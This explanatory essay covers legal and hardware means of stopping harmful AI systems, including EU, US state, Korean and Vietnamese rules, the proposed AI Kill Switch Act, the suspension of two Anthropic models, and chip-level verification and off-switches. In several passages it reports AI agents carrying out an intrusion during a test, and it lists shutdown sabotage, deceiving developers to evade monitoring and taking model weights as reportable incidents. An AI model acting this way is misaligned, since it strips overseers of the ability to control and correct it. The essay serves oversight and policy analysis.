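Some older safety rules specified what to do when information was missing. In 1898 the Metropolitan Railway in London told drivers to stop if they ran over a warning detonator, and then to go on cautiously. If they received no further signal, they had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

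Perez found little of this kind in forty AI laws, standards and company frameworks. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to be able to stop it. Only three, from the EU, Korea and Vietnam, cover an AI system while it is running. The other four deal with suspending a service, halting the spread of illegal content or revoking a licence.

The seven also differ in what triggers a stop. Some rely on the regulated company to judge whether there is a risk, while others let an authority act once it has found a breach of the law. Perez identifies only two triggers that concern risk and do not depend on the company's judgment, one in Korea and one in Vietnam.

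### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also studied what happens in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each coded 1,400 incidents without seeing the other's answers. Perez then excluded the incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, about 80%, nothing stopped the system.

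Of the 241 stops, private organisations such as the developer decided on 76, agencies or governments ordered 58, and 41 came from courts. Platforms and cloud providers made 34. Automatic cut-offs inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch, caused the fewest, at 32.

Perez asked whether anything could have stopped the system in the cases where nothing did. In 632 cases, a stop was possible, but either the legal authority or the technology to do it was missing. In the other 340, someone could have stopped the system but did not. The backup valve at Three Mile Island would belong in the second group. These categories do not show whether people lacked a reason to act or had one and ignored it.

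This group is especially large for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Perez's figures imply that nobody stopped 82 of the 120 agentic systems, and that a stop was available for 47 of those 82 (57%, compared with 35% for all systems). A lack of grounds for stopping might explain some of these cases. But classifying systems by autonomy was among the least reliable parts of the coding, and one coding rule put many doubtful cases in the "available" group.

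The 80% figure depends partly on a narrow definition of a stop. After a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall, the mall withdrew its robots within days, but the study doesn't count this as a stop because the harm was already over. The database also collects things that went wrong, so it probably misses many systems that someone stopped in time.

Using language models to code the incidents adds further uncertainty. Before Perez resolved the differences, the two models' codes for what had stopped the system matched in 80% of incidents, but their codes for whether a stop was feasible matched in only 60%. He also reviewed 24 cases where the codes matched, deliberately choosing harder ones, and changed 5. When he resolved the contested cases the other way, the share of incidents with no stop rose to 86%, so the finding that stops are rare looks fairly solid.

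His finding that legal authority was the missing element in 506 of the 632 cases is less secure, because one rule required the models to count harms from deepfakes and similar content on platforms as legal gaps. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases. For physical harms and agentic systems, the missing element was usually the technology to stop the system.

### The EU's stop button and the duty to suspend

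Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of regulated products. *Article 14*, the Act's rule on human oversight, requires the provider to let the people overseeing such a system interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe halt. They must also be able to monitor the system and interpret, disregard or reverse its output.

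Overseers also need help to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. But the article does not expressly require the provider to give them information from outside the system. An overseer could have a working stop button, a clear display and good training, and still depend entirely on what the system reports about itself.

Under Article 26(5), the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system, must monitor it on the basis of the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to consider that using the system according to those instructions may present a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the national authority.

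That is a low standard of proof, since the deployer needs only a reason to think there may be a risk. The evidence could come from anywhere, including a doctor's complaint or the deployer's own tests. But the Act gives the deployer no independent way to find it, as Perez points out. Suppose a hospital uses a system to read scans and follows the instructions exactly, watching for error messages and low confidence scores. If the system misreads images from a new scanner but reports high confidence, the hospital may see nothing wrong.

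Deployers must keep any of the system's automatically generated logs that they control. This makes it harder for the provider to alter the records later, but the provider designed the system that produces them. A log of confidence scores would reveal the misread scans only if someone compared it with the patients' later diagnoses.

A single deployer may also see too few errors to recognise a fault. Suppose an AI system without a fault makes an average of one serious error a year at each hospital, and a faulty one makes two, with the errors occurring at random. If one hospital sees two errors in a year, that result is only about 1.5 times as likely if the system is faulty, which raises the chance of a fault from 5% to about 7%. If ten hospitals see 20 errors between them, that result is about 48 times as likely if the system is faulty, which raises the chance from 5% to about 71%. Each hospital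 may therefore see no reason to suspend the system, even though their combined records are strong evidence of a fault.

The provider may be the first to see the combined figures, because the Act lets deployers supply data to the provider's monitoring system. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must also inform the provider before the authority. Perez proposes that deployers report to both at once and have access to the provider's testing records. Under this proposal, if a deployer supplied credible evidence, the authority would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a set deadline.

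These duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The first date is for listed uses such as hiring, and the second is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### When people disregard the evidence

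A second source of information helps overseers only if they use it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people do, using a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions, and others worked without it. The computer was very reliable but sometimes wrong, while other indicators available to the participants were always right.

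Participants with the computer missed events that it failed to flag. They also followed its wrong recommendations even when their training and the correct indicators contradicted them. Participants without the computer did better on the monitoring task. The laboratory simulation shows that people can follow a computer's wrong recommendations even with the right information in view, but it cannot show how often professionals would make these mistakes with a current AI system.

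In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that, on the available evidence, people cannot perform the oversight those policies expect of them. Human oversight can then make a faulty system seem acceptable without making it safer.

Staff can also misread an ordinary industrial alarm because it resembles something they have learned to discount, like the hot drain pipe at Three Mile Island. In 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded at a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas. Operators blamed a familiar drainage problem, but liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, was causing the pressure. Its release killed four workers.

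A check is less useful when an overseer disregards its warnings. If an inspection catches 80% of faults but she acts on only half of its alarms, she stops only 40% of faulty systems. Awareness of automation bias may help, but a rule can help more. OpenAI's new rule that staff must pause unless they can quickly disprove a serious warning makes it harder to dismiss the warning with a reassuring explanation.

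The AI Act has one stronger safeguard, for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, though the Act allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The two checks help less if both people look at the same poor image and know the system has declared a match.

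### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and agents. The European Commission can demand access to such a model to evaluate it. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

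A scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a *qualified alert* if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a specific danger that matters for the EU as a whole. An alert may lead to an evaluation. But the panel cannot compel access to the model itself, and its members take part in an evaluation only if the Commission appoints them.

The experts may therefore need access to the model to confirm a suspicion, but the Commission wants a well-founded suspicion before it demands that access. It is reasonable to control access, because models are valuable and the experts could otherwise demand them on a hunch. The experts can also use published research and reports from victims, but if a fault appears only in a company's internal records, they may never have enough evidence to raise an alert.

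Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models commit to restricting or withdrawing a model whose risks are unacceptable, but each company decides whether its own model's risks are acceptable.

### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act require developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. Under both laws, these incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it significantly increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

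| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who normally receives the report | The Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Power to stop the model | None | None |

The definition is fairly precise, but the developer applies it first. OpenAI might have argued that its agents' conduct in July came from a hacking test designed to provoke such conduct, or that the conduct did not significantly increase the risk of a catastrophe. An official could disagree only after hearing of the incident. Even with a deadline, a company cannot report what it has not noticed. OpenAI could not have reported its agents' attack before 20 July, when it discovered that it was responsible.

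Both states publish an annual summary but exempt the reports themselves from their public-records laws, so outsiders cannot easily check a report against what a victim saw. Perez adds that neither law specifies what the office receiving a report should do with it, or ensures that the office has the expertise or legal authority to intervene. A report can still prompt officials to ask further questions, but a court or another agency would need some other legal authority to order a stop.

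Connecticut plans a pilot program in which independent verifiers will assess AI models. Their evidence will be admissible in certain private injury and property lawsuits, but not in the state's own civil or administrative enforcement.

### Triggers in Korea and Vietnam

Under Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer or provider to carry out an emergency shutdown if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to. Because the test concerns the danger, officials need not wait for the company to admit a fault or for an investigation to find that it broke the law.

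Any agency can use the power, but the law doesn't set up a dedicated body to receive warnings or carry out a shutdown. Perez doubts that the law would work in a real emergency. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, provides for research into how to carry out an emergency shutdown. It also lets a minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the responsible agency can order a suspension if necessary. Deployers and users must also report the incident, so the agency does not have to rely only on the developer's account.

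In Vietnam, the authority can also have a system suspended or shut down if it decides that the system poses a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred. This power covers only systems that were already running when the law took effect, and it lasts only until their deadline to comply, which is 1 March 2027 for most systems and 1 September 2027 for those in healthcare, education and finance. For systems that started running later, the law's general power to order a suspension depends on a serious incident.

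Officials can act under either trigger without the company's agreement, but they may have only the evidence the company gave them. For example, a minister may know of a danger only from the developer's own report.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the intrusion. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the national intelligence director, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The bill went to a House subcommittee, and Congress had not passed it by early October.

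Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the act would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and bring in at least $500 million a year. The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Examples include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring or gaining unauthorised access to its own model weights (the numbers that training produces). Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage would also count.

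Deaths and economic damage are visible from outside a company, but by then much of the harm is done. Signs that a system is escaping control could justify an earlier stop, but the developer is usually the one that sees them. The audits and on-site inspections that Anadolu Agency describes would come after an order, to check that the company had obeyed it. The secretary would need similar access beforehand to find out whether an incident had occurred.

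When the company carried out an order, it would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, so investigators could then check whether the grounds for the order had been sound. By contrast, after OpenAI switched to a rebuilt server in July, the agents' messages on the old one were lost.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports that fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. In the July case, the agents had finished their attack before either company knew where it came from, which supports his point about timing. He also fears that companies would meet the government's minimum requirements and stop competing on safety.

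The laws and the bill compare as follows:

| Measure | What can set off a stop | Who decides that the condition is met |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU, Article 26(5), postponed | Reason to think that use may present a risk | The deployer |
| EU, qualified alert and Commission powers | An evaluation that finds a serious risk | The Commission |
| Korea, emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body | The head of any central agency |
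| Vietnam, transitional power | A risk of serious harm | The responsible authority |
| California and New York | Nothing, since the laws require only reports | The developer decides whether to report |
| AI Kill Switch Act, not enacted | A covered incident | The Secretary of Homeland Security |

### The order to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with safeguards that passed sensitive requests to a weaker model. Only a small group of organisations could use Mythos 5. At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US Commerce Department requiring it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

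Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), an Associated Press report, called this the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models. Export controls were designed to keep goods and technology from foreigners, not to stop an AI system. An executive order signed a week earlier did not address who could stop one.

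The US government cited national security, and Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The directive remains unpublished. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the letter did not explain the concern in detail. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* reports that the company complained it had received only verbal evidence.

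Anthropic examined a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It replied that the bypass was narrow, that the weaknesses found with it were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It doubted that any company could make safeguards impossible to bypass, and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases.

If Anthropic was right, finding a bypass was weak evidence of danger. For example, if people can find a bypass in every dangerous model and in 95% of acceptable ones, the likelihood ratio is about 1.05, so finding one hardly changes the chance that a model is dangerous.

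The government could answer that a bypass matters more when the model behind the safeguards can do more harm, and Anthropic itself had restricted Mythos 5 because of its abilities. If the harm is large enough, a small chance of serious misuse could justify a stop. The dispute therefore depended on what the bypass gave people access to. Anthropic published its account, but the government published no specific finding to compare with it.

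The stop also did more damage than one would expect from the order's wording, because it cut off Americans as well as foreigners. If the wider withdrawal doubles the damage from a needless stop, the chance of serious harm needed to justify stopping rises from about 9% to about 17%. Nothing published shows whether officials took this into account.

Both sides had other interests at stake. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and The Indian Express notes that the company had been in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. An outsider could not tell whether the government was acting on good evidence or for some other reason, or whether Anthropic was playing down a real danger, although neither the share sale nor the dispute shows that anyone acted in bad faith.

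Unlike the deployers in the EU example, the government appears to have had evidence that did not come from the system's maker. That evidence could still be wrong or weak, and nobody outside the dispute could test it.

### The evidence for restoring access

The government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that it lifted the controls on both models four days later. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier, a program that detects certain requests, to block the bypass that had concerned the government. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said his department had worked closely with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

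Perez sees some merit in this sequence, because Anthropic fixed a defined problem, the government checked the fix, and access returned in stages. Most laws on stopping AI don't specify how a system may resume. However, a classifier's success in blocking one known bypass is weak evidence that it will block the next. If one bypass was enough for a stop in June, another could lead to a second stop.

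The 2019 grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows that a regulator can act quickly and still keep others informed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft three days after the second of two fatal crashes, before anyone had established the cause. Acting on incomplete evidence was reasonable because another crash could have killed hundreds of people. The FAA published the order and, later, a directive specifying the work each aircraft needed before it could fly again, so airlines, pilots and foreign regulators could judge whether the repairs addressed the fault.

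Courts can also test a regulator's reasoning. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the suspension because the government had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then replaced the order with another that had the same effect.

Perez proposes that emergency orders to stop AI should give reasons, state the conditions for resuming, and expire after a short period unless the government shows again that they are necessary. Perez also proposes prompt access to review for the affected parties. The AI Kill Switch Act would provide part of this by letting a company ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, receive a decision within five days and then go to a federal appeals court, though the company would have to obey the order in the meantime. The bill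 sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for lifting it. It might not have covered the June case, because a user getting around a model's safeguards is different from a system escaping its developer's control.

The government may have good reason to keep some evidence secret, because publishing a working bypass could help people misuse a model. A judge or an outside evaluator with security clearance could still examine the evidence in private and repeat the demonstration on other public models. The government could then publish the evaluator's conclusion on whether the bypass exposed abilities those models lacked, without revealing how the bypass worked.

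## Measuring computing power, and chips that need permission to run

Every AI system runs on chips that draw electricity, give off heat and exchange data with one another. An outsider can measure these things without relying on what the model writes or on its maker's summary of it. *The Law of Stop* found no law in force that reaches the chips or their power supply, but researchers have proposed two ways to use the chips. Inspectors could check a company's claims against measurements of its hardware, and chips could stop working unless someone renewed their permission to run.

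### What an inspector can measure

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, so secret or unpublished projects may be further along. Those that matter most for measurement are:

| What the inspector measures | What it can support | Main weakness | Rating in April 2026 |
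| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power drawn by a data centre | Whether a large group of chips is busy | Other heavy computing looks similar | Usable now for rough detection |
| Cloud providers' billing records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | They leave out companies' own data centres | Usable now |
| Location of a chip | Whether it is where its owner says | The chip must keep its signing key secret | Near term |
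| Register of chips | Whether an owner has declared them all | Older chips may be missing | Near term |
| Operations counted on the chip | Whether a training run exceeded a limit | Makers built today's counters for debugging | Needs research |
| Signed records of a workload | Which program ran | Current AI chips cannot yet do this for jobs spread over many chips | Needs research |

To check a chip's location, a server sends it a message that only that chip can sign, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

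Power use is easy to measure but hard to interpret. Training a large model draws a lot of power steadily for weeks, and a climate simulation can do the same. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes one for the other. Classifiers that also use network and chip data have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where the operator wasn't trying to disguise it. Even without disguise, most of the jobs a classifier flags could be something else. If 20 of 1,000 jobs are large training runs and the classifier correctly identifies 95% of each kind, it flags 19 of the 20, along with 49 of the other 980.

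A power meter is more useful for confirming that computing has stopped. If a company says it has shut down a whole data centre, the meter should show a sharp fall in power use. Many pauses are narrower. In August 2026, OpenAI paused internal activities involving its Astra model that did not meet stricter security controls, while development continued. Permitted work could have kept the chips just as busy, so an inspector would have needed to know what they were computing.

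### Accounting for the chips' time

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the inspector's job into two parts. The inspector has to check that a company accurately described the computing it declared, and that it declared all of its large-scale computing.

An inspector can look for undeclared jobs by adding up the chips' time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. The inspector uses power sensors to estimate how much work the chips did and compares this with the declared jobs. If her estimate could be off by 5% of the total, the company could hide up to 360,000 chip-hours, the same as 500 chips running all month. The method therefore suits rules on very large training runs, which use thousands of chips for months.

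Devices on the cables between chips could provide further evidence by recording the data that passes through them. Companies could add some versions to chips they already own, and both sides could examine the devices before trusting them. Baker and colleagues say that many of these technologies still have to be built or tested against determined cheating.

### Re-running part of a training run

To check that a declared training run took place as described, an inspector can repeat some of it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a procedure:

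1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model that the chip is holding. It records a *hash* of the copy, a short code that in practice no other copy would produce.
2. The company keeps a transcript of the run, which includes the training data, the settings and versions of the model saved along the way.
3. The inspector chooses chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and collects the hashes.
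4. The company supplies the transcript that it says produced each copy. The inspector starts from one saved version, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the results.

The copies have to be made at random moments because a company that knew the schedule could swap in a fake model just before each one. The inspector repeats only some segments because a full re-run would take as much computing as the original.

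Suppose the company has falsified 5% of the segments. After the company commits to a transcript, the inspector picks 60 segments at random and re-runs them. Each has a 95% chance of being genuine, so the chance that all 60 are genuine is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. She has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment, if each re-run is conclusive.

| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 60 re-runs include one | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance |
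| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

For long runs, these figures hardly depend on length. With 10,000 segments, re-running 60 takes 0.6% of the original computing. But small falsehoods are much harder to find. They can matter because adapting a finished model typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train it, according to research that Ansari cites.

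The re-runs may also be inconclusive, because the same training steps do not always give exactly the same result. If a re-run exposed a false segment only half the time, the chance of catching the company that falsified 5% would fall from 95% to 78%. If 1% of genuine segments also failed to match, 60 re-runs would produce at least one mismatch for 45% of honest companies. Finding a mismatch would then be only about twice as likely with the dishonest company as with an honest one, so the inspector would have to investigate further before treating a mismatch as grounds for a stop.

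With a verified transcript, outsiders could settle questions they now have to ask the company, such as whether automated graders read a model's reasoning during training. Ansari rates the technique as still needing research. Baker and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes how to detect data and code designed to pass a partial re-run.

Shavit also estimated that the world would need about 232 inspectors, each examining 1,000 chips a year, to catch training runs of 10²⁵ operations. At that size, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The estimate assumed 10 million chips worldwide, more than five times the stock in 2022, and a larger stock would require more inspections.

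### What the measurements miss

Inspectors can sample only the chips they know about. By 2023, manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features that Shavit's procedure needs, and governments may be unable to find them all. Developers have also trained models with up to 10 billion parameters using computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. These models are much less advanced than the leading ones, but the method makes it easier to train a model without one large, visible data centre.

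A company that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, the company will hide a data centre, and the better check will not help. Baker and colleagues therefore also propose interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers. These need little new technology, but they may fail if only a few loyal people know about the cheating.

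Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and few would hand their data and models to an inspector, especially one from a rival country. Shavit suggests re-running the segments on a small group of computers that both sides trust, as do Baker and colleagues. The inspector would learn whether the results match without taking the data away. Somebody has to pay for those computers, the sensors and the inspectors. Copying a model during training can also delay the run, because other chips may have to wait.

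Even a complete record of a company's computing does not show what an AI system will do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were running on the company's own computers in a test it had authorised, so a power meter would probably have shown nothing unusual. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verifying compliance with a technical rule, such as a limit on training, does not establish whether the rule makes anyone safer. But if inspectors can establish which models a company has trained and is using, they can at least be sure they are testing the right ones.

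### The comparison with nuclear inspections

Shavit's proposal draws on nuclear safeguards. The same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one, just as the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. Countries declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the declarations by visiting sites, installing cameras, sealing containers so they can tell whether anyone has opened them, and taking samples from the surroundings.

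Ansari similarly recommends that tampering with chips should leave traces that an inspector can find. Making chips tamper-proof may be unrealistic, especially against a government with a specialised laboratory, but opening and altering thousands of them one by one would be slow and expensive.

Chips are harder to track than uranium because they emit no radiation that border detectors could pick up. Anyone who obtains a trained model can also copy it. Computing power is a less direct measure of danger, too. Highly enriched uranium is direct evidence that a country has material it could use in a weapon, but the number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do, and developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing.

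The IAEA also depends on the consent of its members and cannot switch off a reactor remotely. Some proposals for AI chips would let a regulator switch off the chips remotely.

### Chips that stop by default

In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed operating licences for the AI chips in data centres. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew each licence periodically, and a chip without a current one would not run. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so part of the idea is already in commercial use.

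*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a version meant to withstand people with physical access to the chip. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would each control an essential function, such as addition or the routing of data. A block generates a random number and sends it to the authoriser, who returns a signed licence for that number. The number is different each time, so nobody can reuse an old licence. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its usage allowance, which falls with every operation it permits. When the allowance reaches zero, the block disables the function it controls.

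Petrie chose an expiring licence because a regulator can't reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that someone has hidden, shielded or disconnected. He estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of a leading AI chip, and an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. Ansari thinks the blocks may need to be larger to resist attackers who disturb the circuits or read their electrical signals.

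None of this is ready. Petrie's earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), suggested that a simpler version might run in the firmware (built-in software) of existing chips within a year, though it would be easier to defeat physically. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use, and reports that nobody had yet made Petrie's blocks or tested them against physical attack.

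### Evidence to continue

A licence that expires makes a system stop by default, so someone must find a reason to keep it running rather than a reason to stop it. Similarly, an 1898 Metropolitan Railway rule told drivers to treat a missing signal as a sign of danger.

The best argument for this reversal is that it would give the company, which usually has the evidence, a reason to share it. The system in the first section has a 5% chance of a serious fault, which would do ten times as much harm as a needless stop. An overseer with no other information should let it run. But if a regulator announces that she will renew the licence only after an independent inspection, the company has a reason to arrange one. If it does so before the old licence expires, a sound system that passes never has to stop.

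Licences could also let governments halt large-scale AI development on chips that companies already own, which is why *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls them a "pause button".

If a regulator withdraws her approval at a random moment during a four-day licence, the chips will run for another two days on average, about as long as the July attack on Hugging Face lasted. Shorter licences would stop the chips sooner, but they would also leave less time to fix a problem with the renewals.

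### The cost of needless stops

Chips could lose their licences for reasons unrelated to safety. A network could fail, a security block could be faulty, or someone could destroy the authoriser's keys. Without backups, losing the keys would disable the chips permanently. Suppose 100 data centres each renew their licences every week, and one renewal in 1,000 fails. That would cause about five needless stops a year, or about 37 with daily renewals at the same failure rate. Petrie recommends backup keys, licences that last for days, and emergency ways to deliver licences, if necessary by transporting storage devices.

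Disabling chips can also stop much more than the suspect system. Suppose ten equally valuable systems share a data centre. One may be faulty, and the other nine are sound. If the harm from a fault would be ten times the harm from stopping one sound system, the regulator should stop the suspect system alone when the chance of a fault is above 9%. If she can only stop all ten, the threshold rises to 91%, because she would also stop nine sound systems. Petrie suggests that later designs could license particular models or tasks, which would let the regulator be more selective.

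### Who holds the keys

Whoever renews the licences could shut down another country's AI industry, or threaten to. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the chipmaker Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chips, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* by the American think tank CSIS. CSIS warns that foreign buyers may turn to other suppliers if they associate American chips with built-in enforcement.

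Several governments could share the keys, but it matters how many must sign each renewal. Suppose five governments hold keys, and each independently fails to sign in time on 5% of occasions. If all five must sign, 23% of renewals will fail. If three signatures are enough, only about 0.1% will. Because licences expire, requiring all five signatures also lets any one government stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Requiring only three prevents this, but it also lets a thief forge a licence with three stolen keys instead of five.

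### What a renewal should depend on

Perez argues that the effect of renewable licences depends on who decides whether to renew them and on what evidence. Petrie's paper does not cover who should decide. A chip manufacturer would have a commercial reason to renew, because renewal would let its own customers keep using its products. A regulator might not have that interest but could still depend on the developer for information.

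The chips could supply some of the evidence themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses adding a separate processor that would produce verifiable claims about what an AI chip had done and would do. But if one manufacturer made the processor, the chip and the off-switch, a single flaw could affect all three. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) found that no single technique protects well enough against tampering during design and manufacture. Power sensors from another supplier would be less likely to fail for the same reason as the chips.

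A licence can achieve little without independent evidence. Volkswagen already had to prove that its diesels met the rules, and regulators still approved them for years. A regulator that renewed chip licences every few days could make the same mistake each time if it relied on the developer's own report.
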